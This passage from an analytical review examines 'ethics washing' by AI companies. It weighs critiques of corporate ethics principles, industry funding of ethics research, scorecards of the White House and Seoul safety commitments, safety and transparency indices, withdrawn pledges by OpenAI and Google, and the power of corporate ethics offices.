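- If the problem is harm, such as discrimination, a government should look for safeguards that reduce the harm.
- If covert tracking fails to treat people with equal respect, safeguards may not be enough, and there is a case for banning it.

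Bietti calls most corporate ethics a façade. An in-house philosopher may be able to get a face-recognition system corrected because it misidentifies Black people more often than white people. But if the company won't let the philosopher ask whether the police should have the system at all, the inquiry stops where it would be most valuable. Bietti thinks the limits on what an ethicist may question matter more than the ethicist's intentions.

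The charge of ethics bashing does not fit every critic. Munn's stated target is principles, and Green explicitly warns critics against giving up on moral philosophy. Bietti also criticises Paul Nemitz, a lawyer who asked which of AI's challenges can be left to ethics and which need enforceable, democratically made rules. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Bietti replies that nobody can make or interpret law without moral commitments. Legal positivists would dispute this, but Nemitz's point holds either way. Even if every statute expresses a moral view, courts can enforce statutes but usually cannot enforce a company's principles.

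### Principles as a concession

Lily Hu, also writing in *Technology Ethics in Action*, argues that companies take a risk when they talk about ethics. A company that does so concedes that the public may judge its conduct by moral standards, and it may be unable to control the demands that follow. On this view, a company's ethical principles can be useful even if it published them cynically.

Hu draws a discouraging parallel with human rights. Governments have used the language of rights to pursue their own interests, and Hu thinks the human rights movement settled for modest aims after the failure of more ambitious projects, such as the 1974 proposal for a New International Economic Order. But Hu denies that this was inevitable, and thinks the outcome for technology ethics is still open. Hu finds grounds for "cautious hope" in the Google employees who pressed the company into dropping bids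 for military contracts and dissolving its advisory council on AI within days.

These examples don't clearly show that principles helped. Google wrote its AI principles after employees' objections had led it to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, so the principles cannot explain that success. According to Green, the company was aggressively pursuing new defence contracts a few years later. The advisory council fits Hu's argument better, since Google gave employees something to object to by setting up the council and choosing its members.

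Critics could make much more use of a specific principle, such as "we will not sell face recognition to the police", than of a vague one. That may be why industry members of the European expert group were so keen to avoid "red lines".

### How a sincere ethicist can serve a display

Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) accuses technology companies of typically hiring ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects, while refusing any change that would slow development or cost money. This can happen even when the ethicists are honest. Lisa Herzog and four colleagues, including van Maanen, describe two cases in their Daily Nous essay. In the first, which is based on a real case, a law professor they call Sarah refuses to advise a surveillance project because it conflicts with legal norms and human rights. The applicants list her as ethics adviser anyway and win the grant,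 and the funding agency does not answer her complaint. In the second, a doctoral student called Adam joins an AI project after hearing that the team will carry out his recommendations, but his colleagues dispute or ignore them. Even if Adam's work is excellent, his employers can tell the public that they have an ethicist without acting on his advice.

Researchers may not be able to tell that they are part of a display. A company might endow a professorship because it expects a particular scandal, and the applicants could not know this. In a comment below the essay, Paula Boddington, who has written a book on AI ethics, recalls taking a job almost 20 years earlier on the ethics of an EU-funded genomics project. She says the research was already under way and there was basically nothing for an ethicist to do, but including the post had improved the project's chances of funding. Such stories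 show that the practice exists, but they can't establish how common it is.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' funding of universities with that of the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking causes lung cancer, American cigarette companies promised in over 400 newspapers to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a body to fund research, and by 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people choosing the projects, usually lawyers, turned down any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 liability trial, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the industry had supported. The funders did not need scientists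 to lie, because they could select people who were sincerely interested in other questions.

Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had recently published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When student funding and past jobs are included, 32 had some financial tie. However, the share with direct funding was also 58% among professors working on AI in general (48 of 83), so these figures aren't evidence that companies single out ethicists. They also don't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Mittelstadt, for example, discloses that his travel was previously reimbursed from DeepMind funding, but he wrote one of the best-known criticisms of the industry's principles.

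Some researchers welcomed the comparison with tobacco, but according to New Statesman (2021), one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". That seems unfair, as Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent and argue that funding distorts research even without it. They concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, that the harms of algorithms are harder to demonstrate than deaths from smoking, and that no lawsuit has exposed the companies' internal documents as happened with tobacco. They also admit to using the comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes, which is not evidence about AI. Another difference is that tobacco companies were hiding the answer to a factual question, while a company that funds work on biased algorithms may get accurate results and distort research only by leaving some questions unstudied.

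Refusing a company's money can make research harder, since researchers often need the company's permission to study its systems. Some ethicists also stay on dubious projects because they expect a replacement to do worse. Herzog and colleagues answer that this reasoning could excuse almost anything. They argue that academics should agree on limits together, so that each knows the others will not cross them. This might work within universities, but companies could still hire consultants, who would not be bound by the agreement.

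### What the positions disagree about

Almost no finding about how companies behave would refute Bietti's defence of moral philosophy. The other positions depend more on factual claims, which researchers could test.

| Factual claim | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles delay binding laws | Munn, Green | Laws arrive just as early where companies and governments have published principles |
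| Work on principles takes resources from better work | Munn | Organisations that spend more on principles also spend more on audits |
| Principles need duties and penalties behind them to change conduct reliably | Mittelstadt | Experiments find that codes of ethics reliably change decisions without enforcement |
| Ethical language makes companies easier to hold to account | Hu | Protests succeed as often at companies that never mention ethics |
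| Company funding distorts research on AI ethics | Abdalla and Abdalla | Funded and unfunded researchers ask similar questions and reach similar conclusions |

Several of these claims could be true together. A set of principles might delay a law by two years and then supply the aims its drafters adopt. Munn would be right about the delay, but the principles would still pass Mittelstadt's test if the law gave developers enforceable duties to the people their systems affect.

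## Company documents and promises compared with conduct

Hu hopes that ethical language makes companies easier to hold to account, but that depends on somebody comparing the language with what the companies do. Their published documents are the obvious place to start, since anyone can read them. Some researchers have analysed only the wording, while others have looked for evidence that the companies kept each promise.

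### Counting a company's words

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* traces OpenAI's public vocabulary from December 2015 to July 2025. The research team collected 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications that mention ethics. They used a program to count 75 concepts year by year, grouping word forms such as "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one concept. They also read the documents that contained "ethics" or a related word, and noted where the word appeared and how OpenAI used it.

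Only 16 of the web articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those did so only once. In 2024, the peak year, the articles mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. The article with the most mentions was about a new compliance chief whose old job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 used such a word in the text. These words were more common in formal publications (31 of 180, or 17%), and two of the three publications that used them most had co-authors from outside the company.

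Counts like these are easy to misread. They are raw totals, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more. Words can also have technical meanings. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a program chooses its actions, so the word's 143 appearances in the 2017 web articles are not evidence of an early interest in government. The research team caught this ambiguity by looking at the surrounding phrases.

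They report significant ethics washing, but their evidence doesn't show it, because they never compare OpenAI's words with its conduct. A company that stops talking about ethics and starts talking about safety may have narrowed its concerns, or may just have picked a more precise word. It may even be making fewer ethical claims than before, which leaves less for its conduct to contradict. The counts do show which concerns OpenAI advertises, which gives investigators a reason to check its safety claims first.

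### Automated detection

In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) used the quarterly disclosures of 4,892 companies listed in mainland China to build a program that looks for AI washing by comparing companies' claims with other evidence. The program picks out each claim a company makes about its AI, about 14 per quarter on average, and finds the five most relevant images or video clips from the company's reports and earnings calls. It judges whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It also looks at evidence that is harder to fake, such as patents, job advertisements for AI specialists, research spending and purchases of computing equipment. It then produces a risk score from 0 to 100.

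One manufacturer said AI inspected the products on all 12 of its production lines with 99.7% accuracy, but its demonstration video showed a person checking the parts by hand. The company had applied for no AI patents in two years and had advertised no AI jobs. The program gave it a score of 87.

On disclosures from 2024 and 2025, 89% of the cases the program flagged were ones Wen and Guo had labelled as AI washing, and it caught 87% of all such cases. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.88. A version that read only the text scored 0.66. Adding images, video and checks of individual claims raised the score to 0.82, and adding data on patents, jobs and spending raised it to 0.88.

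These figures may overstate the program's accuracy. Wen and Guo's rule for finding candidates for the AI-washing label selected companies that talked about AI more than most of their industry while investing in it less. Experts reviewed only 8,000 of the 88,412 cases, and the program receives much the same kind of investment data as the rule, so it may have partly learned to reproduce the rule. However, the program did well on a more independent check, identifying 89% of the 1,247 cases in which China's securities regulator had confirmed a violation.

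Wen and Guo warn that a false accusation could ruin a young company's chances of raising money. They found that 41% of the program's false alarms involved early-stage companies with ambitious but sincere plans. They recommend using the scores only to decide which cases a human expert should look at first. This is sensible, especially since a flag is more likely to be wrong when AI washing is rare. If a regulator ran the program on 1,000 disclosures, of which 124 were AI washing, the same share as in the data, the program would correctly flag about 108 and wrongly flag about 13. If only 20 were AI washing and the error rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag about 17 and wrongly flag about 15.

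Researchers who study climate disclosures use a simpler measure they call cheap talk, which is the share of a company's climate commitments that are vague. They train a language model to sort the commitments into specific and vague ones. A company would score 80% if eight passages made vague promises, such as to "lead on climate", and two made specific ones, such as to cut its factories' emissions by 30% by 2030.

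Neither method could detect ethics washing without changes. Wen and Guo's program would need ethical claims specific enough to check, and records of conduct, such as how many products an ethics office had delayed or stopped. It would also need confirmed cases to learn from and a threshold for how large a mismatch counts. Its present evidence would not carry over well, because advertising for AI engineers is decent evidence that a company is building AI, but hiring ethicists may itself be ethics washing. The cheap-talk score would need a second step to check whether the company kept its commitments, because the precision of a promise does not show whether it was kept.

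### Why greenwashing is still hard to measure

Researchers have studied greenwashing for much longer than ethics washing, often with better data, and still disagree about how to measure it. *Measuring greenwashing* (Bernini, Giuliani and La Rosa, 2023) reviewed 127 empirical papers published between 1990 and 2022. Only five dealt with cases that a court or another official body had confirmed. The rest studied presumed or hypothetical greenwashing.

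Of the 127 papers, 52 quantify greenwashing itself. In 38 of these, researchers asked people, mostly consumers, what they thought of a company. In 13, they calculated the gap between an index of what the company disclosed and an index of how it performed. These methods can easily give opposite results, since consumers may distrust an honest company or trust one that deceives them skilfully. The gap method usually compares a company with its peers, so it would find no greenwashing if every company in an industry exaggerated by the same amount.

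This reflects a disagreement about what greenwashing is. Besides the dispute over intent, Bernini and colleagues describe researchers who count a company as greenwashing only once the media or a campaign group has accused it. Research on ethics washing has inherited these disputes, and it has no measure of conduct equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide to compare with what companies say.

### The White House commitments

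A more direct method is to take a list of promises and look for evidence on each. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies agreed, for example, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous flaws, to protect the models from theft, and to report on the models' capabilities and limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76% of cases and settled the others in discussion with their colleagues.

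The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had had only five months since signing. The worst results concerned protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.)

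Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scores therefore don't show that the companies broke nearly half of their promises. A company with excellent security could score zero because it didn't disclose its measures, and it might have good reasons not to. Some of the companies also barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

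The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, because the White House had not defined what "protecting children" required.

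Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven to sign averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The commitments may have had little to do with the difference, as the first group may already have been working in ways that matched them.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do if a model came close to posing them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

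This promise is easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. At the February 2025 deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) judged that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. By late 2025, when there were 20 signatories, 12 had published a framework. The other eight breached the commitment by not publishing one, which can be established without knowing what they do in private.

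*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. Firm wording earns more than phrases like "may consider", so the grading is something like a cheap-talk measure applied by hand. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting provisions that already exist.

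Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' promises, not whether the companies kept them. They say they may underrate a careful company that writes little down and overrate one that writes well but does not follow through. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

### Indices of safety and transparency

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on far more than their promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, collected evidence up to June 2026 under 37 headings, including test results, lawsuits and whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and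 Mistral failed.

The table gives the results for every company that appears in at least two of these three assessments.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety index, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
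| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 |

The assessments rank the companies in broadly the same order but differ on how well any of them is doing. Anthropic does well when judged against a vague list of commitments it signed, but poorly against the standards of nuclear safety. None of the figures measures how often a company keeps its word.

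The experts on the index's panel had no rule for missing evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others thought it worth noting that there were no reports of retaliation at these companies. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. Whether a company returned it was one of the 37 headings. Including this heading is close to Biddle and colleagues' view that a refusal to answer is some evidence against a company, although a company could also refuse because it distrusts the people asking.

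Such distrust would have some basis. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several members of the panel share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Another heading is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, which measures its opinions more than its conduct. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers choose the safety controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low grades, but not why it signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework.

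A company's overall grade can also hold steady or rise after it weakens its safety commitments. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Yet the scores of the three highest-scoring companies had hardly changed since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published seven months earlier. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66, and Meta's rose. The panel's comments are therefore a better guide than its grades to whether companies keep their promises.

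The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford began in 2023, avoids the problem of missing evidence by measuring disclosure itself. Its 100 indicators include training data, computing power and a model's effects once people are using it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though new indicators and newly added companies could explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A low score shows that a company is secretive, but not that it is hiding misconduct.

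### Broken, withdrawn and unproven promises

A company may have kept a promise even if it has published no proof. To call a promise broken, an investigator needs evidence that the company did something the promise ruled out, or missed a deadline. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model's properties. Even this example is somewhat open to dispute, because xAI's framework was still a draft.

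Companies can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed from its framework the commitment to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons at length. Nobody who reads the new framework will be misled about what Anthropic has promised. Explaining the decision does not make it right, and one of the index's experts thought it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

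A company that rewrites its promises without explanation is harder to judge. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would oversee it; the next referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The company also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old threshold gave doubling the pace of 2020–2024 as an example, while the new one uses a comparison to unspecified "historical rates". xAI's draft contained specific limits on its models' capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking, and the final framework, published a month after the model's release, no longer had them. Stelling and colleagues allow that such changes may reflect learning, but without a stated reason an outsider can't tell whether the company learned something or found the old promise inconvenient. The timing of xAI's change gives more reason to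 suspect the latter.

Some promises have so many conditions that a company is unlikely ever to break them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, all agreed to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The condition is defensible, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But as long as no such agreement exists, the companies can continue at full speed without breaking the promise, so their conduct is little evidence of whether they meant it.

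### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

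OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into the rest of its research. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as what it had said the previous July.

Altman's version of the promise was not quite the same as the original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 1,000 a few years later. The original pledge would come to 20 units and Altman's version to 200. Altman's version is therefore larger but also looser, because "safety efforts" could include work that a company needs anyway to sell its products, such as filters that stop a chatbot from giving offensive answers. The original pledge was for research that had no immediate commercial use.

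It is less clear than the headlines suggested that OpenAI broke its original promise. The four years run until July 2027, and the company could in principle have planned to use most of the computing power towards the end. That seems unlikely, given that it dissolved the team in the first year. The reports are good evidence that the team got much less than it expected, though they come from former staff and unnamed sources. OpenAI most likely fell short early on and then restated the pledge in terms that were easier to meet. It could refute this by publishing how much computing power it used for alignment and what it counted as alignment.

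The case also shows a limit of scorecards that rely on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports to treat all companies alike. Under that rule, a scorer would have seen OpenAI's announcement of the pledge but none of the evidence that the company was not keeping it.

### Google's weapons pledge

When Google published its AI principles in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, it listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post about the new principles that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments sharing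 democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

Google withdrew the commitment fairly openly, although the post concentrated on the new principles and readers had to compare the versions to see what had been removed. Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but outsiders would find it much harder to show that a company has violated those principles than that it has built a weapon.

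The explanation may well be sincere. Plenty of people believe that democracies need advanced AI for their defence, and a company can change its mind about that. A commercial explanation is that the ban had become more expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, and that they and Google DeepMind now seek defence partnerships. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we cannot distinguish them from the deletion alone. Internal documents might help if they discussed the value of particular contracts.

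Google withdrew the ban, and the behavioural definition doesn't count a company as ethics washing over a promise it no longer makes. That is better than keeping the ban on the website while building weapons. Still, an engineer who joined Google in 2019 because of the ban had relied on a promise that the company could cancel at any time. In Spence's terms, the ban was a weak signal while few customers were asking Google for weapons, because Google gave up little business by keeping it. Google dropped the ban once that business was growing, which is a reason to put less weight on its remaining principles wherever they would be expensive to keep.

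## Ethics offices: case studies and the people who work in them

A company's principles are more believable if someone inside has the authority to enforce them even when doing so costs the company money. Many technology companies have an office that supposedly does this. Microsoft has an Office of Responsible AI, Salesforce has an Office of Ethical and Humane Use, and Twitter had a Trust and Safety Council, which it disbanded in 2022. Outsiders rarely see such offices at work, and learn about them mostly from the companies' own descriptions, disputes that reached the press, and employees willing to talk.

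### When an ethics office has power

Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't promote them. Its staff may be sincere and give excellent advice that everyone else ignores. The test is therefore whether the office has power, meaning the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do.

To explain where a department's power comes from, they use strategic contingency theory, which David Hickson and four colleagues published in 1971. The theory looks at a department's place in the organisation rather than at the personality of its head. A department has power if it meets three conditions, each at least to some degree:

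- It copes with uncertainty that affects other departments. An ethics office might work out how users or regulators will react to a product, and get the design changed in time.
- It is hard to replace. Few people know enough about both ethics and machine learning to notice which technical decisions could hurt someone, and can also get along with engineers who want to be first to market.
- It is central. Its work connects with the work of many other departments, and the organisation's main business would quickly suffer without it.

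Biddle and colleagues think an ethics office will meet these conditions only if somebody puts pressure on the company. The pressure might come from customers, campaigners, a government with a law like the EU's AI Act, or people the company needs to keep, such as major investors and engineers with scarce skills. This pressure is hard to keep up. Campaigners have limited money, politicians may depend on technology companies for donations, and executives who mean well also have financial interests.

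The centrality condition does not fit ethics offices well. A factory's machines soon stop if its maintenance crew walks out, but a company that closes an ethics office may well release more products if the office had been blocking them. Biddle and colleagues point out that several technology companies closed their ethics offices without apparent disruption, and take this as evidence that the offices were not central. The lack of disruption could equally mean that the offices had been effective at blocking products. A better sign would be whether the company went on to release products that the office had stopped. The condition works as intended where a law requires the office's approval, because closing the office would then hold up every launch.

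Biddle and colleagues accept the objection that a powerless office may do some good, since its posters about social responsibility might lead a researcher to think about people she would otherwise have forgotten. They claim only that such an office is performative, not that its organisation must be ethics washing.

### Questions for an investigator

Biddle and colleagues turn the theory into three groups of questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator could try to answer. These are some of the most telling.

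| What to find out | Questions |
|---|---|
| **Is it a genuine ethics office?** | Does it set specific requirements for other departments, and justify them by the company's stated values? Can employees report problems to it in confidence? |
| **Does it have power?** | Which projects need its approval? Has it ever refused one or demanded substantial changes? Do other departments consistently comply? |
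| **Can it monitor others, and can others monitor it?** | How do its budget and staff compare with those of the research teams? Who assesses its work? Can the company dismiss its members? Are current and former employees free to criticise the company? |

The question about refusals is probably the best of these, but the answer "never" is ambiguous, because developers who know that the office will reject a certain kind of product may stop proposing it. An investigator should therefore also ask about projects that changed after a conversation with the office. The answer "three times last year" means little if the company was about to cancel those projects anyway.

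An investigator can ask the company the questions, read the office's charter and budget, watch the office at work, or submit a complaint and see what happens. Biddle and colleagues leave the investigator to judge how many good answers are enough, so two investigators could reach different verdicts on the same office.

### What silence implies

If a company does not reply, Biddle and colleagues count that as some evidence of ethics washing, because a company that advertises its ethics owes the public answers. If it supplies evidence of favourable answers to the first two groups of questions, they see good reason to think its ethics office is genuine and has power.

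The argument moves rather quickly from a company's duty to answer questions to what its silence shows about its ethics office. A company may wrong the public by refusing to answer, but how much the refusal reveals about the office depends on how often companies with real ethics offices also stay silent. Nobody has measured the relevant rates, but suppose, for illustration, that half of all advertised ethics offices are symbolic and that 80% of the companies with symbolic offices ignore a researcher's questions. If only 20% of the companies with real offices do the same, there is an 80% chance that a silent company has a symbolic office. If 60% of them do, because their lawyers advise them not to answer anyone, the chance is only 57%.

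Favourable answers can mislead, because a company with a good communications department can write thoughtful paragraphs about an ethics office that does nothing. Records of a project that the office stopped are harder to invent.

### Google's advisory council

The main example in Biddle and colleagues' article is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced on 26 March 2019. The council was supposed to consider difficult questions that arose under Google's AI principles, including questions about topics such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its members were volunteers from outside the company who would meet four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because people inside and outside the company criticized its membership.

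The council fails the test for power. A group that meets every three months could not have helped much with the uncertainties developers face from week to week. No product needed its approval, so it could not block any. Google also managed without the council, although it lasted only nine days, which was hardly long enough for anyone to come to depend on it.

This is a judgment of the council's design, because Google closed it before anyone could see what the company would do with its advice. Advisers without formal authority sometimes have influence, particularly if they can resign in public. Whether the council was ethics washing is also less clear than the critics suggested. Google announced that the members would provide "diverse perspectives to inform our work", which a council without authority could have done. There is a mismatch only if Google signalled more than that, as it arguably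 did by presenting the council as a way to help implement its principles.

The council collapsed because of its membership, not its lack of power. If Google had picked less controversial members, the same powerless council might have lasted for years and attracted little criticism.

### Offices with power that still fall short

Even when an ethics office has power, the company's conduct can fall well short of its advertising. Biddle and colleagues describe three ways this can happen.

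An under-resourced office acts on its values but is too small for the organisation. It might review early research proposals and never see the finished products, or make systems easier to explain but have no time for privacy. If ten people have to review 2,000 projects a year, each person has about one working day per project, which may be enough for a spelling checker but not for software that helps decide who gets a loan.

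A selectively committed office makes exceptions when its rules become inconvenient, typically because a launch is close. The people who grant an exception may sincerely believe that the product is safe and that a review would only waste time. An investigator could ask for a list of the exceptions and the reasons given for them. If the office granted most of the exceptions in the week before a launch, the deadline is probably the real reason.

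A co-opted office uses its power to protect wrongdoing. Biddle and colleagues imagine one that makes sure research subjects give informed consent but covers up misconduct that would harm the organisation's finances and reputation if exposed. This office would do well on the second group of questions, since other departments obey it. An investigator would have to find out who can dismiss its head and whether its staff can take a complaint outside the company. The example shows that power is not enough to make an ethics office trustworthy, though Biddle and colleagues claim only that an office with power is not *merely* symbolic.

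### Ethics suppression

These types do not explain why a working ethics office would lose its influence. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, blames competition. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. This can happen without anyone being hostile to ethics. As companies race to release products, reviewers get less time. They may be able to advise but not to delay a launch. Engineering, legal, policy and product teams share responsibility, so it is unclear who should act on a concern.

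Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using corporate documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. Frimpong examined each company's ethics structures, the authority those structures had, the competitive pressure on the company, whether staff could get a concern acted on, and how these factors affected ethical oversight. All four companies had visible responsible AI programmes. According to Frimpong, these programmes were often only advisory, and competition limited their influence further.

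That may well be true, but the comparison gives little support for it. Frimpong deliberately selected companies that faced strong competition and had a documented controversy. This excluded any company that faced the same competition but kept its ethics office strong and avoided public controversy. The sample also included no companies under light competitive pressure for comparison. A better design might follow one ethics office over several years and count how many projects it stopped before and after a rival's big launch.

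Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft, but still counts the company as support for the theory because its well-developed review system remained exposed to commercial pressure. This raises another problem, since it is hard to see what Microsoft could have done to count against the theory. Frimpong acknowledges that a single researcher interpreted all the material without access to internal records, and says the study was meant to develop a theory, not to measure how common suppression is.

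Frimpong distinguishes suppression from ethics washing because suppression concerns the authority of ethical oversight, not the sincerity of a company's commitments. Under the behavioural definition the two overlap, since a company that keeps advertising an ethics office after the office has lost its influence is ethics washing, even if the company was once sincere. The idea is useful because influence can fade without any change to the organisation chart, so an investigator should ask what the office has refused recently. Frimpong also suggests minimum testing periods and protected time to resolve concerns before a launch. A company that adopted these would create dated records for an auditor to check.

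### What ethics staff say about their work

Interviews bring us closer to what happens inside companies. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without any special responsibility for ethics. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. (The names below are pseudonyms.)

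Few of the ethics staff met open opposition. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, found that everyone said they were happy to help. Problems arose when helping took time. Product managers controlled the schedule and budget, and teams often came to the ethics staff only after training a model, when they were about to release it. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought early conversations would have prevented most of the resentment, and wondered why teams left the review so late.

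Companies made things worse by judging teams on figures such as revenue or monthly users and asking ethics staff for numbers of their own. James, a doctoral student on an internship, had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing down how people used it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who received a tool for measuring fairness would ask what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Companies also kept reorganising their teams, giving James three bosses in three months and breaking up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

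Ethics staff had no authority, so they had to persuade people. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out which member of a team the others listened to and make sure that person was in the room. Kate very rarely used words like "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Counting such words to detect ethics washing can therefore miss real ethics work that is described in other terms.

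Siva, a director, had no such duties. He said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to estimate how many product managers know of such teams, but an ethics team is unlikely to be central to product managers' work if they haven't heard of it.

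Ali and colleagues interpret all this as decoupling, which takes two forms: a company has a policy that nobody follows, or people follow a policy that has little to do with its intended result, as when staff spend months defining a measure of fairness and the products stay the same. They expect the second form to be common in AI ethics, because results are hard to measure and the public would see an ignored policy as a moral failure. They also consider the usual charge of ethics washing too simple. Some interventions succeeded, but success depended on who happened to be on the product team.

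A small minority of interviewees described a more formal process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". These interviewees mostly liked the system. This modestly supports Biddle and colleagues' emphasis on the power to withhold approval, though nobody checked whether the products turned out better.

The interviewees are not a representative sample. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. We can't tell which way this skews the results. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have been the most afraid to. The refusals also show that people have ordinary reasons for staying silent, so we can infer less from a company's silence if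 its managers have similar reasons.

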